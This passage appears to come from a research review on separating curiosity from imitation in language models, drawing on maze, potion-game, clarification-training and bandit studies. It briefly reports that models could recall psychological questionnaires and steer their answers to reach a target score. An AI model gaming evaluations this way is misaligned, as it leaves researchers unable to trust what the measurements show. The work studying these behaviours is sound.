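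A rough calculation shows why these rewards differ so much in the noisy part. Suppose someone has made 200 moves, half among the 50 random pictures and half among the other eight. They have seen each random picture about twice, which gives it a novelty of about 4.6, and each of the others about 12 times, which gives it a novelty of about 2.8. The random buttons also still give a surprise of ln 50, or 3.9 nats, to someone who knows exactly how they work and has no information left to gain.

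The novelty model outperformed three rivals, none of which was a network trained on people's choices. It predicted a little over 40% of choices in the first round and over 60% in the fifth, compared with 33% for guessing, so much of the early behavior is still unexplained. The team calls the model a summary of the data that may not describe the real mental process.

### Using noise to test a language model

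If a language model played the same game with words in place of pictures, a model imitating these participants should keep returning to the noisy part. A model seeking information gain should visit it, learn that the results are random, and leave. The decline in visits matters because a model that pursues only the goal would also avoid the noise. To show that the early visits were made to gain information, the researcher can add a region of the same size whose buttons follow a learnable rule. An information-seeking model should stay there longer than in the noisy part, until it has learned the rule.

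A drawback of the maze for this purpose is that it contains 101 random buttons, two on each noisy picture and one on the path. An agent that learns about each button separately would keep gaining information for a long time, while one that realizes they all work alike would lose interest quickly. With a single button, such as the one on the lamp, this difference matters much less.

The number of choices the test needs depends on how persistent people are. If people would still press the lamp's button 80% of the time after 100 presses, compared with 13% for the information seeker, each of an imitator's choices would provide about 1.2 nats of evidence, and three choices would be enough for a lead of 3 nats. If people would press only 30% of the time, each choice would provide about 0.1 nats, and the test would need about 30 choices.

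A language model that persists is harder to interpret than one that leaves. Persistence is evidence against a reward for information gain, but a curiosity model that seeks novelty would also persist. Novelty-seeking best described the human players too, so an accurate imitator and a novelty seeker would make nearly the same choices in this maze.

Other kinds of noise may separate curiosity from imitation, because people don't always like noise. In *Contributions of expected learning progress and perceptual novelty to curiosity-driven exploration*, Poli, Meyer and colleagues (2022) had 55 people guess where three cartoon characters would reappear from behind a hedge. They could switch characters at any time and earned nothing for correct guesses. One character's position was very noisy around a fairly stable average, another's had little noise but its average often shifted, and the third was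 in between. When a person's learning progress was one standard deviation higher, the odds of switching away were about 12% lower. People didn't get better at predicting the noisiest character, and they liked it least.

The two studies are compatible if people are drawn to new things to look at but not to randomness itself. In the maze, noise brought up a picture the person had seldom seen, while behind the hedge it only moved a familiar character. The money in the maze may also have mattered. Researchers need to test people on the same noise the language model will see, because they can't assume that people will persist with every kind of noise.

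A button that produces a new string of random digits with each press might be a better test. A model that seeks novelty by counting how often it has seen each string should keep pressing, because every string is new. People would probably get bored after a few strings, so an imitator would stop too. An information seeker would also stop, so this task separates novelty-seeking from imitation, but separating imitation from information-seeking still requires the lamp or the maze.

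### Six potions and no prize

People in the maze could look for money. Any interest in information should be easier to see in a task with no payoff. Molinaro and colleagues used such a task, a potion-making game, in *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task*, which compared 175 people from an earlier experiment with five language models.

On each turn, the player picks one of six potions to make, then selects ingredients in order. The flask fills only if the recipe is right. Easy potions take two of the four available ingredients, which allows 12 possible recipes, and hard potions take all four, which allows 24. After 12 practice turns with assigned potions, the player has 144 turns with a free choice of potion. A surprise test then measures how many recipes the player has learned. People received nothing extra for learning recipes.

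The team ran each language model 50 times, adding every choice and result to the next prompt. They measured how varied a player's choices were using *goal entropy*, which is 0 if the player always picks the same potion and ln 6, or 1.79 nats, if the player picks all six equally often. The table gives averages.

| Player | Goal entropy (nats) | Correct recipes during free choice | Correct recipes on the surprise test |
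|---|---|---|---|
| People | 1.67 | 40% | 64% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.51 | 70% | 99% |
| GPT-5 | 0.12 | 87% | 22% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.12 | 7% | 16% |
| Qwen3 32B | 0.20 | 68% | 19% |
| Centaur | 1.41 | 26% | 17% |

GPT-5 typically found one recipe that worked and kept making that potion. This gave it the highest score during free choice, but it got 22% on the surprise test, where a player who knows only one of the six recipes gets about 17%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 also nearly always stayed with one potion, usually without ever finding the recipe, and the potion it chose most often was the first on the menu in every run.

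The results aren't random, so the expected information from trying a recipe is the uncertainty about whether it will work. The first attempt gives 0.29 nats for an easy potion and 0.17 for a hard one. As the player rules out recipes, the next attempt becomes more informative, reaching 0.69 nats when two are left. Once the player has found the recipe, making the potion again gives no information. A curiosity model therefore predicts that the player will work on one potion until it is solved and then move to another.

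GPT-5 did the opposite, which is evidence against a strong reward for information in this task. The evidence is weakened by the instructions, which describe a game about creating potions. A model may therefore treat a full flask as a payoff, and a large value weight could then outweigh a real interest in the other recipes. To remove the payoff, the researcher would have to make every result equally successful, for example by having each mixture turn some color.

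Gemini 2.5 Pro comes closest to the information seeker. Its 70% success rate means about 43 failed attempts. A player who never repeats a failed recipe would need about 45 failures on average, including those in practice, to solve all four easy potions and both hard ones. Gemini's near-perfect test score confirms that it learned the recipes. But a player who wanted to master the game, or an imitator of thorough players, would behave in much the same way.

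### What a difference from people can show

On the study's measures of behavior, all five models were further from the nearest human participant than people typically were from each other. This counts against the simplest imitation explanation, that a language model does what a participant in this experiment would do. A predictor fitted to the 175 people would give a goal entropy near 1.67, which is far from GPT-5's.

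Centaur's only extra training was to predict people's choices, yet its behavior in this game differed from people's on almost every measure. A model can therefore differ from people because it imitates them badly. It may also imitate other people, such as writers of game guides, or have learned in post-training to repeat whatever succeeds. None of these explanations involves curiosity, so a model's choices support a curiosity model only if they differ from people's in the direction that the information reward predicts.

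Goal entropy can't replace this kind of prediction, because random sampling can raise entropy. At the usual temperature of 1, Centaur's entropy was 1.41 nats, not far below people's. At a temperature of 0, it fell to 0.01, so most of the variety came from random sampling. The same change lowered Gemini's entropy only from 1.51 to 1.30, so its variety came mainly from the changing history of the game.

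Amayuelas and colleagues argue that language-model agents in general explore by sampling, and that "curiosity" should apply only to systems that choose actions for the expected improvement in their predictions. The sampling description fits Centaur well and Gemini less well. Their definition of curiosity also requires the improvement to last beyond the current context. The potion game can't test this because the whole history stays in the prompt.

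The team also tried to make the models more humanlike by telling them they were university students taking part for course credit. This barely affected GPT-5, whose entropy was 0.08. Gemini's rate of repeating its previous choice of potion fell from 53%, close to the human rate of 54%, to 33%. Asking for written reasoning raised Qwen's entropy from 0.20 to 0.73 but lowered GPT-5's to 0.04. Converting a visual game to text does not fully explain the results, because GPT-5.4, a later model that played through a web browser as people had, reached an entropy of only 0.30 and often repeated choices that had failed.

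### Invented words and familiar structure

A language model might have learned how a player of such a game behaves from the many stories about potions in its training data. Molinaro and colleagues therefore ran a version in which potions became "daxes" and ingredients became "blickets", with names such as "wub" and "toma". Most results hardly changed, so potion stories evidently did not cause the main pattern. GPT-5's entropy was 0.03 and Centaur's was 1.34, while Gemini's median was 1.61, the same as before.

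The task was still familiar despite the new words. The rest of the instructions were in ordinary English and described a search for the right combination through trial and error, which occurs in many puzzles and repair manuals. Psychologists have also long used one of the new words, "blicket", in studies of how children work out causes, so it could suggest an experiment about exploration.

Language models can infer a lot of meaning from structure alone. In *The unreasonable effectiveness of pattern matching*, Lupyan and Agüera y Arcas (2026) replaced most content words in a text, such as nouns and verbs, with random nonsense and asked models to translate it back. Gemini 2.5 Pro turned a nonsense passage about "phlaints" into a nearly correct account of how US federal law overrides state law. It also worked out that a sports report posted on the day of the test, too recent to be in its training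 data, was about an American football player's contract, though it got the teams wrong. In a text adventure written in an invented vocabulary, models that couldn't define the words beforehand worked out roughly correct meanings after playing for a while.

If a model can recognize a contract negotiation from its grammar and a few numbers, it can probably recognize "one option is untried" in any vocabulary. An imitation predictor would then apply what it has learned about people in that situation. *Deflating Deflationism* (2025) similarly argues that a question on a test of mental ability may still count as contaminated if it only slightly varies a known task. It adds that people's performance on such tests also depends on earlier experience, so no obvious line separates new tasks from old ones.

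A researcher can also change the structure, for example by inventing a device whose past results alter what its buttons do. However, *LLMs are not stochastic parrots* (2026) found that, in tasks with invented languages, models had noticeably more trouble following rules when they couldn't use existing structure in familiar ways. So a model that stops exploring a very strange device may just be confused. Before interpreting its choices, the researcher should check that the model can state the rules and predict the result of a button it has already tried.

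An unfamiliar structure also weakens the imitation predictor, because nothing like it appears in the training data of either a base model or a network trained on human behavior. The researcher then needs people to play the new game so that the predictor can be tested. Without that test, a curiosity model's better predictions are little evidence of curiosity.

### When the experiment is in the training text

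Published experiments pose a different problem because a paper describes both the task and the result. A model that recognizes the task can produce the expected result without having the tendency the experiment was meant to measure.

*Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal* (Bose, 2026) separated these possibilities by varying whether the prompt named the experiment or presented it as a routine task, and whether the content was the textbook version or an invented equivalent. One experiment was Solomon Asch's conformity test, in which several people give the same obviously wrong answer about the length of a line before the participant answers. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B never conformed in 120 trials when the prompt didn't name the experiment. When the prompt named it, the model conformed in 83.3% of trials with the textbook lines and 39.2% with invented symbols. Two Llama models hardly ever conformed,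 whether or not the prompt named the experiment.

The name could have prompted the model to recall Asch's results, or it could have acted as an instruction to conform. Bose leaves both explanations open. Either would be a serious problem for a curiosity experiment, because a prompt that mentions "exploration" or "the noisy-TV problem" might produce exploration that would not otherwise occur.

The same four-way design works for the tasks in this section. Naming the experiment doesn't change what the language model can learn from the lamp, so a curiosity model based on information predicts the same choices in all four versions. An imitation predictor can predict that the choices will change, and if it is a base model reading the same prompt, the researcher can check whether it predicts the right change.

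Recognition doesn't always affect the results. *CogGym* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gave language models the materials of published experiments and asked for the titles of the papers. Gemini 3.1 Pro named the exact title for 29 of 175 experiments. The closeness of its answer to the real title did not correlate significantly with how well its responses matched people's (correlation 0.11). However, recalling a title is a narrow measure of what a model remembers. The collection also contains no tasks in which later trials depend on earlier choices, as they do in nearly every exploration task.

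Questionnaires are especially easy to contaminate. *Quantifying Data Contamination in Psychometric Evaluations of LLMs* (2025) tested 21 models on four widely used psychological inventories. The models could recall the questions and scoring rules, and could adjust their answers to reach a target score. A high score on a published curiosity questionnaire would therefore be poor evidence for either curiosity or imitation.

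### Charging for information or giving it away

Two further manipulations change how much reason the model has to look without changing the task. One penalizes each look, and the other gives the model the answer before it can ask, so any interest in the information is already satisfied.

Under the softmax rule, the model is equally likely to buy or refuse when the price times the value weight equals the information times the information weight, so the highest price it will usually pay is proportional to the information. Suppose this price is 10 points when the model thinks two answers are equally likely and learning the answer gives 0.693 nats. If the model is already 90% sure of one answer, the information is 0.325 nats and the price should fall to 4.7 points. After 100 presses of the lamp, one more should be worth only 0.07 points.

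The test of curiosity is whether a model will pay more for an answer when it is more uncertain. Buying fewer answers as the price rises is not enough, since people also buy less of what costs more and an imitator would copy them. The test is most useful for questions that the people who wrote the training text could answer and the model can't. An imitator would probably pay little or nothing for those answers, because the people it copies didn't need to buy them.

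What the model gives up to get information also has to affect its choices. Points with no use may have no effect, so a better option is to take away a turn in a game where turns earn payoffs. Modirshanechi and colleagues required no such sacrifice in their maze because it would have introduced additional confounds, and it could do so here too. A model might forgo the information because of a value weight learned in post-training, for example from penalties on unnecessary tool calls. To measure that weight separately, the researcher can include choices between payoffs where neither option offers anything to learn.

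Supplying the answer in plain words seldom distinguishes curiosity from imitation. A curious model should stop asking because it has nothing left to learn, and an imitator should stop because people rarely ask about something they have just read. The researcher needs to give the answer in a form that the model reads easily but most English-speaking writers couldn't, such as the shop's closing time in Icelandic or in a simple code. A curious model should then stop asking, while an imitator should continue.

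The researcher has to confirm that the model has understood the message by having it forecast the closing time in a separate copy of the conversation. A second version should contain an equally long Icelandic message about something irrelevant. If the questions stop in both versions, the foreign text has merely distracted the model. An imitator might also infer from the message that the writer reads Icelandic, and the base model's forecast can show whether this happens.

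| Manipulation | Information-gain seeker | Novelty seeker | Imitation predictor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Many random results, each one new | Stops | Continues | Does what people do with that kind of noise |
| A price on each look | Pays in proportion to what it can learn | Pays for anything new, even noise | Pays what people in that context would pay |
| The answer in plain words | Stops asking | May still look if the source is new | Usually stops asking |
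| The answer in a form most writers couldn't read | Stops asking | May still look if the source is new | Continues asking |

The lamp allows a similar test. Before the first press, the researcher tells the model that 1,000 earlier presses gave 503 reds. One more press would give roughly 0.0005 nats of information about the rate, so an information seeker has almost no reason to try it. A person might well press the button once or twice anyway to see it work.

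### Choosing tasks by simulation

These manipulations combine into thousands of possible tasks, which vary in the kind of noise, the price, the wording and the number of earlier results. A researcher can use a computer to find the combinations on which the two models' predictions differ most. Statisticians call this *optimal experimental design* and have worked on it since the 1950s.

For a single choice between looking and not looking, let *p* be the curiosity model's probability of looking and *q* the imitation predictor's. If the two explanations are equally plausible, the expected information about which is right is

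*U* = *H*[(*p* + *q*)/2] − (*H*[*p*] + *H*[*q*])/2,

where *H* is the entropy of a yes-or-no choice with that probability. *U* is 0 when the models agree and reaches 0.693 nats when one is certain the model will look and the other is certain it won't.

On the first press of the lamp, both models might predict 0.80, so *U* is 0. After 100 presses, predictions of 0.13 and 0.30 give a *U* of 0.022 nats. If the answer is present in a form that most writers couldn't read, predictions of 0.10 and 0.80 give 0.28 nats, more than twelve times as much. The researcher would run this last task most often and keep a few of the others to estimate the adjustable numbers.

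The predictions depend on those numbers, so they aren't known exactly in advance. The computer draws many plausible values for each model, simulates the model's choices on every candidate task, and averages the results within each model to get *p* and *q*. Averaging within each model first is important. For example, if half the plausible information weights give a curiosity model a 0.1 probability of looking, the other half give it 0.9, and the imitation predictor always gives 0.5, then both averages are 0.5. One choice on this task would reveal a lot about the information weight but nothing about which model is right.

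*Online Simulator-Based Experimental Design for Cognitive Model Selection* (Aushev, Clarte and colleagues, 2023) presents a method that repeats this process during the experiment. It selects a task, records the response, updates the probabilities of the models and their parameters, and selects the next task. The method needs only simulated choices, so it also works for models whose likelihoods are too complicated to calculate. In simulated studies of memory, signal detection and risky choice, it was about as accurate as methods that need likelihoods. It usually took less than a minute, compared with about an hour for competing methods.

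The method scores a task by how much information it gives about the adjustable numbers as well as about the models, so a researcher who wants only to separate curiosity from imitation should use the average-first version of the score. The method also assumes that a response depends only on the current task and the model's fixed settings, but choices in exploration depend on earlier choices and results, so the researcher should treat a whole game as one response.

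An automated search for tasks on which the models disagree will also find tasks on which one of the models is wrong. An imitation predictor may give an extreme forecast for a strange prompt because its training data contained nothing similar, and the search will pick that prompt because the extreme forecast creates disagreement. As in a recovery test, the candidates should include simple models, such as one that always takes the first option on the menu. Before running the selected tasks on the language model, the researcher should give them to a group of people and discard those on which the imitation predictor fails to forecast what people do.

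## Changing the training text or the stage of training

A researcher can also keep the task fixed and change how the model is trained. If a model asks questions because human writers did, training it on text by writers with different habits should change how it asks, even if its knowledge stays the same. There would be no reason to expect this change if the model asked because of a built-in reward for information.

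Changing the training can help tell curiosity from imitation even when no task can. Given the same information, a model that perfectly imitates curious writers behaves like a curious one on every task, but a second copy of the imitator trained on incurious writers wouldn't explore. Networks trained on simulated players already show this on a small scale, since those trained only on expert play mostly failed to explore.

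### Two corpora with the same facts

The ideal experiment uses two collections of text about the same shops, machines and people, with every fact appearing equally often in both. In the inquisitive collection, writers who lack a fact usually ask, look it up or try something, while in the other they usually guess or carry on without it. The researcher trains identical networks from scratch on each collection, then gives them the same divergent tasks, in which the writers and the network know different things.

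Suppose writers who lack an answer ask 80% of the time in the inquisitive collection and 20% in the other. Imitation predicts that the networks will ask at these rates wherever the writers would have lacked the answer, even if the networks know it. Other results are possible:

| How often the networks ask | What they ask about | What this supports |
|---|---|---|
| More after inquisitive text | What the writers didn't know | Imitation |
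| More after inquisitive text | What the network doesn't know | A habit that came from text but now follows the network's own ignorance |
| Equally often after both | What the network doesn't know | A tendency to seek information that doesn't depend on the writers' habits |
| Equally often after both | No relation to what either knew | An effect of the prompt, or a failed intervention |

If the networks learned the habit of asking questions from text but asked about gaps in their own knowledge, people who say that a good enough imitator is curious would be partly right.

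Each trained network counts as one subject. Networks trained on the same text still differ, because training involves random choices such as the order of the documents. Suppose their asking rates vary with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. With three networks per collection, the difference between the two groups' average rates has a standard error of about 8 points. That is small enough to detect a gap of 60 points but not one of 15.

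Rewriting each passage is a safer way to make the uninquisitive collection than deleting questions from ordinary text. For example, "I didn't know when the shop closed, so I rang, and it's six" becomes "The shop closes at six," which keeps the fact. Deleting a question-and-answer page removes the answer too, so a model trained without the page may have more gaps to ask about and less practice at asking. It may not even know how to phrase a question. After training, the researcher checks that both groups of models predict the facts equally well and can write a sensible question when told to.

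Deletion can also remove too little. *Rewriting History* (2025) added or removed pretraining documents relevant to particular facts. Both changes consistently affected what models learned, but removing the documents didn't always prevent a model from learning the fact. A habit as widespread as asking questions would probably be even harder to remove.

Training several networks from scratch is expensive. *Train Once, Answer All* (2025) reduced the cost by running ten experiments in a single training run, changing only 1.8% of the text in total. A researcher could use this method to add two invented professions to the training text, one whose members constantly ask questions and one whose members never do. If the model asked more questions when writing as a member of the first profession, it would have learned to imitate both habits, but the experiment wouldn't show which habit it follows when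 writing as an assistant.

### Experiments that changed the text

The closest experiment to this design concerns reasoning habits. In *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners*, Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues (2025) gave two small base models the same reward training on Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. Qwen-2.5-3B reached about 60% accuracy and Llama-3.2-3B about 30%. Before this training, Qwen already tended to check its work and abandon failing approaches, while Llama rarely did either.

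The team then sorted mathematical web pages by whether they contained such habits. A language model rewrote both sets in the same format, producing 8.3 million tokens of each. After further training on the habit-rich text, Llama improved under the reward about as much as Qwen did and kept the habits, but it improved little after training on the habit-poor text.

Worked examples of the puzzle had a similar effect, and examples with wrong answers helped as much as those with right ones, provided they showed the habits. Filler of the same length didn't help. A model can therefore pick up a habit from text whether or not the text is correct, and the matched-corpus design depends on this. But the two sets of web pages came from different documents, so their facts weren't matched. Abandoning a failed calculation also differs from seeking information from the world.

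*Teach reality, not ethics* (2026) shows why a control text matters. It trained Qwen2.5-7B further on decision-making stories about the shared welfare of people, nature and AI. The model's rate of finding options that protected all three rose from 55% to 82.5%. Training on a control text, with similar writing of the same length but without that content, lowered the rate to 42.5%, so practice with careful decision writing didn't cause the rise. However, the study used only one training run, and the fall after the control text amounts to just five of 40 scenarios.

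The closest evidence on admissions of ignorance compares existing bodies of text. In *Internal Knowledge Without External Expression*, Chen, Lian and colleagues (2026) trained a network with 318 million parameters on 1.56 billion tokens of Classical Chinese, the literary language of China until the early 20th century, with no post-training. They measured its *perplexity*, which rises as text becomes less predictable, on three kinds of prompts, with 92 of each. It averaged 31 for real historical events, 75 for invented ones and 133 for real people doing invented things. They ran a similar test on four English and three Japanese models, and real history was more predictable for six of all eight models.

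The team then counted phrases such as "I don't know" in the models' answers. The Classical Chinese model used them in 8.3% of answers to familiar kinds of question and 3.5% of answers to unfamiliar ones. Officials in the old texts often wrote "this foolish minister does not know" as a courtesy before giving a confident answer, and the model apparently learned the habit. The English models used such phrases in about 3% to 6% of answers, with no significant difference between familiar and unfamiliar questions. The Japanese models, trained on Wikipedia and other web text, used them in less than 1% of answers.

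A model that imitates its training text would behave this way, admitting ignorance where the writers did. But the evidence is limited. The English models answered 10 familiar and 20 unfamiliar questions, and the Japanese models answered five of each, 30 times per question. The Chinese difference comes from seven snapshots of one training run, which aren't independent, and the team calls it suggestive. Counting set phrases also misses other ways of expressing doubt.

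In the English and Japanese tests, Chen and colleagues counted phrases of uncertainty in answers to one set of questions but measured perplexity on a different set of prompts, so the results don't show how uncertain the models were about the first set. The training texts also differed in language and subject, and the models differed in size. Chen and colleagues conclude that the conventions of the training text entirely determine how often a model expresses uncertainty. To establish that, a researcher would have to vary the conventions within one language while keeping the facts the same.

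Training an existing model further on human questions takes much less compute. In their study of curiosity across cultures, Borah and colleagues compared Yahoo! Answers questions from 18 countries with questions that six models wrote when told to adopt each nationality. On measures of style such as ambiguity and open-endedness, the models' questions varied less between countries (standard deviation 0.029) than people's did (0.079). They then trained LLaMA-3-8b on questions from Brazil, Britain and the Philippines, which narrowed the gap between the model and people by up to 50%.

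The trained models also responded to 70 statements that invited a follow-up question. The model in which only a small added component was trained asked questions 75% of the time, and the one whose whole network was retrained did so 20% of the time. The original model, told to be a curious agent, asked none. The two trained models were also trained on different mixtures of data, so the training method may not explain the difference between them.

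The training examples paired a conversational statement with the human question that followed it, so a model imitating them would also respond to statements with questions. The result shows that a modest amount of text can change how often a model asks questions, but it doesn't show whether the model asks about things it doesn't know.

### Comparing checkpoints

A researcher can find the stage at which a tendency appeared by giving the same tasks to different *checkpoints*, which are copies of a model saved during training. These can include the base model, the version trained to follow instructions and the version trained by *reinforcement learning* (learning from rewards for its own behavior). Instruction training usually uses example replies, so a change at that stage may just be imitation of new text. Reinforcement learning doesn't require examples to copy, so a change at that stage is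 harder to explain by imitation.

Published studies report both decreases and increases in question-asking or exploration with further training. *STaR-GATE* (2024) cites earlier work in which training on human ratings was associated with fewer follow-up questions. *OpenThoughts-Agent* (2026) compared an agent before and after reinforcement learning on the same 100 programming tasks, with three attempts at each, and found that the largest changes were increases in exploratory activity. The agent's transcripts kept getting longer after its reward had stopped rising, so some of the extra activity probably achieved nothing.

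The result also depends on how exploration is measured. *Know Thy Reasoner* (Choraria, Gerogiannis and colleagues, 2026) compared base and post-trained versions of three model families on difficult mathematics problems, and the base models spread their attempts over more approaches. Measured by variety, post-training would count as reducing exploration even if it also made the models check more files or ask more questions. Comparisons between checkpoints therefore need tasks on which a model seeking information would be expected to make particular choices.

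Engländer, Althammer and colleagues (2026), in *Agents Explore but Agents Ignore*, used a more specific test. They put a complete solution in the agent's workspace and recorded whether the agent came across it and, if so, whether it opened or used it. They trained the same model on either a broad set of computer tasks or a narrow set involving everyday apps, and concluded that narrow training reduces curiosity about unexpected finds.

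On the broad benchmark, the narrowly trained model used the solution in 40.8% of runs, compared with 50.3% for the other model. But it also found the solution less often, in 65.6% of runs compared with 79.7%. When they found it, the two models used it at almost the same rate, about 62% and 63%. On the app benchmark, the corresponding rates are 4% and 7%, so the conclusion holds better there, although both models nearly always ignored the solutions they found. An agent might also ignore a file labeled as the solution because using it looks like cheating.

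Settings can affect a model's behavior as much as training does. When Engländer and colleagues raised the reasoning effort of another model, gpt-oss-120b, from low to high, the share of discovered solutions it used rose from 18% to 46% with no change in its weights. Comparisons between checkpoints therefore have to use the same tools, prompts and reasoning effort.

Researchers can separate the effects of pretraining and finetuning by finetuning different base models on the same datasets. In *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025) trained two base models on each of two instruction datasets, with three random seeds per combination, and scored the 12 resulting models on 32 cognitive biases. Models with the same pretraining resembled each other more than models with the same instruction data did. But both groupings were weak. On a scale where 1 means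 perfectly separate groups, grouping by pretraining scored 0.10 and grouping by instruction data scored 0.03. The base models also differed in architecture, so the training text may not explain all of the resemblance. The same design would work for curiosity if researchers measured how often each model asks questions instead of its biases.

### When asking pays

A model may also ask questions because post-training rewarded asking or searching. Under this third explanation, the model need not be copying people or valuing information for its own sake.

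Li, Wu and Meng (2026), in *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?*, trained a version of Qwen2.5-7B to ask for missing details. The model answered questions about financial tables. Some questions left out a necessary detail, such as the year, which the model could request from a simulated user. Training rewarded correct answers and added a bonus when the model asked about a question that people had labeled ambiguous. The model received an equal penalty for not asking about an ambiguous question or for asking about a clear one.

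Another reward depended on how much the user's reply helped. It was 0.3 times the rise in the log probability that a fixed copy of the model gave to the correct answer. If a reply raised that probability from one half to 1, the log probability rose by 0.693 nats and the reward was about 0.21. This isn't an intrinsic reward in the usual sense, because calculating it requires the correct answer, which the model doesn't have.

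| Training | Asks about ambiguous questions | Asks about clear questions |
|---|---|---|
| Examples only | 0% | 0% |
| Reward for correct answers | 8.7% | 3.5% |
| Correct answers and helpful replies | 17.1% | 3.6% |
| Correct answers and the ambiguity bonus | 76.3% | 16.7% |
| All three rewards | 87.3% | 26.0% |

The ambiguity bonus accounted for most of the effect, and the reward for helpful replies mainly made the questions more useful. Yet a curiosity model would fit the final version's behavior well. On this mixture of questions, a model that predicted the two asking rates would score about 0.11 nats per question better than one that predicted the same rate throughout, and would be 3 nats ahead after about 27 questions. Someone who didn't know about the training could easily take this as evidence of an interest in information.

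The trained model asked about only 5.6% of questions in one trivia test and 9.4% in another, although it was often wrong when it had to answer directly. It may have learned to recognize ambiguous wording without learning to notice its own ignorance. This is weak evidence, since a person who asks a trivia question may not know the answer either. All the results also come from single training runs.

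Training on examples can teach a model to time its questions well without reward. In *When to Ask, When to Answer* (2026), only one of the reinforcement-learning methods did at least as well as training on examples. In one run of another method, the model learned to stop after a single question even when it needed two or three.

Text and reward can also work together. *Learning to Learn from Language Feedback with Social Meta-Learning* (2026) inserted questions into a model's example conversations before reinforcement learning. The model asked questions from the start of reinforcement learning and kept asking them, while a version without the inserted questions was slow to start asking. On a test with incomplete instructions, the full training made the model more than five times as likely to ask for clarification.

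A change during reinforcement learning can rule out pure imitation of the training text. Suppose a base model gives a 20% probability to a question coming next, whether or not it can answer without help. After reinforcement learning, the model produces a question 20% of the time when it can answer without help and 70% of the time when it can't. Sharpening or flattening the base model's probabilities can't explain this difference, because it would leave the two rates equal. For this comparison, the base model must be given a record that describes an assistant, because otherwise post-training might have changed only whom the model imitates.

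The same change doesn't show that the model has an intrinsic drive. Suppose a reply gives 0.693 nats of information when the model lacks the answer and 0.056 when it nearly has it. An information weight of about 3.5 would explain the difference in asking. But the reply might also raise the chance of a rewarded answer, from 50% to 100% in the first case and from 99% to 100% in the second. A value weight of about 4.6 would then explain the difference with no information weight.

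Exploration that carries over to new tasks is also weak evidence of curiosity. *When Greedy Wins* (Chen et al.) found that exploration learned through reward transferred to other kinds of bandit more reliably than exploration learned by copying an expert program. But a model can learn a general strategy for earning rewards without being interested in information for its own sake.

A better test is to offer the answer when it can no longer affect the reward, for example after the model has submitted its final reply. The answer still carries 0.693 nats of information, so a curious model should keep asking about 70% of the time. A model that asks only to improve its result should go back to asking 20% of the time or less. But a model could also keep asking out of habit, because training may have taught it to ask when uncertain without teaching it to check whether the answer is still useful.

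To find where such useless questions come from, a researcher can vary both the training text and the reward. Half the networks train on inquisitive text and half on uninquisitive text. Within each half, some networks then earn rewards on tasks where asking helps, and the others on the same tasks with every fact supplied. If the useless questions appear only in the networks trained on tasks where asking helps, the reward produced them. If they appear only after inquisitive text, under either reward, they came from the writers' habits. If they appear equally in all four groups, neither explanation is enough, and there is a serious possibility that the networks have an interest in information that arose some other way.

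## Judging published claims that a language model is curious

Few published studies of curiosity in language models run the full comparison described so far. Their results can still be useful, but a reader has to work out which conclusions would hold if the model were only imitating people. Six questions, asked in this order, expose most of the problems:

1. Did the researchers compare the curiosity model with an imitation predictor? Beating random choice or a model that cares only about payoff isn't enough, because the people being imitated explore too.
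2. Whose uncertainty went into the curiosity term? It may be the language model's own, that of an ideal reader, or just a count of earlier choices.
3. Did they simulate data from both explanations and check that the analysis picked the right one? Recovering the adjustable numbers of a single model is a different and easier test.
4. What did they hold out? New runs of the same prompt support a much narrower claim than new tasks do.
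5. Did the task make the two explanations disagree?
6. Could post-training have rewarded the behavior?

If nobody tested an imitation predictor, a good fit can't show that the model is curious rather than imitating. The other answers determine what the study does support.

### When uncertainty is a count of choices

In *Large Language Models Think Too Fast to Explore Effectively*, Pan, Xie and Wilson (2025) had language models play Little Alchemy 2, a game in which players combine elements to make new ones. Players start with water, fire, earth and air and can discover 720 elements, but only 3,452 of the 259,560 possible pairs produce anything. Each model made 500 attempts, with its inventory and earlier attempts in the prompt. On average, OpenAI's o1 discovered 177 elements, GPT-4o discovered 35, and Llama 3.1 discovered 25 in its 70B version and 9 in its 8B version. People averaged 42 in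 their first 500 attempts.

The team then used uncertainty and empowerment to predict which elements a player would choose. Uncertainty is higher for elements the player has used less. Empowerment, in this study, is how much an element can lead to. For example, "human" leads to 83 new elements and "alien" to one. Most of the models gave empowerment almost no weight. o1 gave it more weight than people did, and also had the highest weight on uncertainty. Pan and colleagues conclude that most language models explore mainly because of uncertainty, while people and o1 balance the two.

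The uncertainty score is √[ln *T* / (*t* + 1)], where *T* is the number of attempts so far and *t* is how often the player has used the element. After 100 attempts, an unused element scores 2.15 and one used 20 times scores 0.47. The score is a poor measure of what the player could learn. The game always gives the same result for the same pair, so the player learns nothing by repeating a failed pair. But if the player has used the two elements only in that failed attempt, both still score 1.52 after 100 attempts.

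The effect of temperature also casts doubt on the measure. Raising the temperature makes a model's sampling more random and can't give it an interest in information, yet the weight on uncertainty rose sharply. A model that keeps reusing a few elements gets a low weight, and randomness spreads its choices more evenly. The weight on empowerment didn't change significantly, but it has a different problem. The team raised an element's empowerment after each successful use, so a player who simply reuses whatever just worked would seem to seek empowerment.

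The human records cover 29,493 players and about 4.7 million attempts, which is enough to train an imitation predictor, a network that predicts a person's next pair. Pan and colleagues used the records as a benchmark for people's scores and weights, and they report no recovery test or held-out scoring. The game is also poorly suited to separating curiosity from imitation, because players have published lists of working pairs online. A model that remembers such a list would choose elements that lead to many others, even without a preference for keeping its options open. GPT-4o had presumably seen similar lists and still did badly, so memory alone can't explain the results. Training to reason may also matter, since DeepSeek-R1, another reasoning model, reached roughly the human level.

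Even if all these models are imitators, o1 still discovered far more than people did, and the others wasted many attempts on pairs they had already tried. But the claim that uncertainty or empowerment motivated their choices would then not hold.

### An uncertainty bonus with the wrong sign

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Comparing Exploration—Exploitation Strategies of LLMs and Humans*, used a better measure of uncertainty in two slot-machine tasks. In the first, the player makes ten choices between two machines whose average payoffs stay fixed, and in the second, 300 choices among four machines whose averages drift. The human data came from 45 people in the first task and 31 in the second. Each language model played 300 games of the first and 15 of the second.

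The main model of choice is

*P*(*k*) ∝ exp{β[*Q*(*k*) + φ*S*(*k*) + ρ*R*(*k*)]}.

*Q* is the estimated average payoff of machine *k*, *S* is the standard deviation of the belief about that average, and *R* is 1 if the player chose the same machine last time and 0 otherwise. A φ of 1 means that the player values one extra point of uncertainty as much as one extra point of payoff. The table gives the average φ for people, some of the language models and two standard programs.

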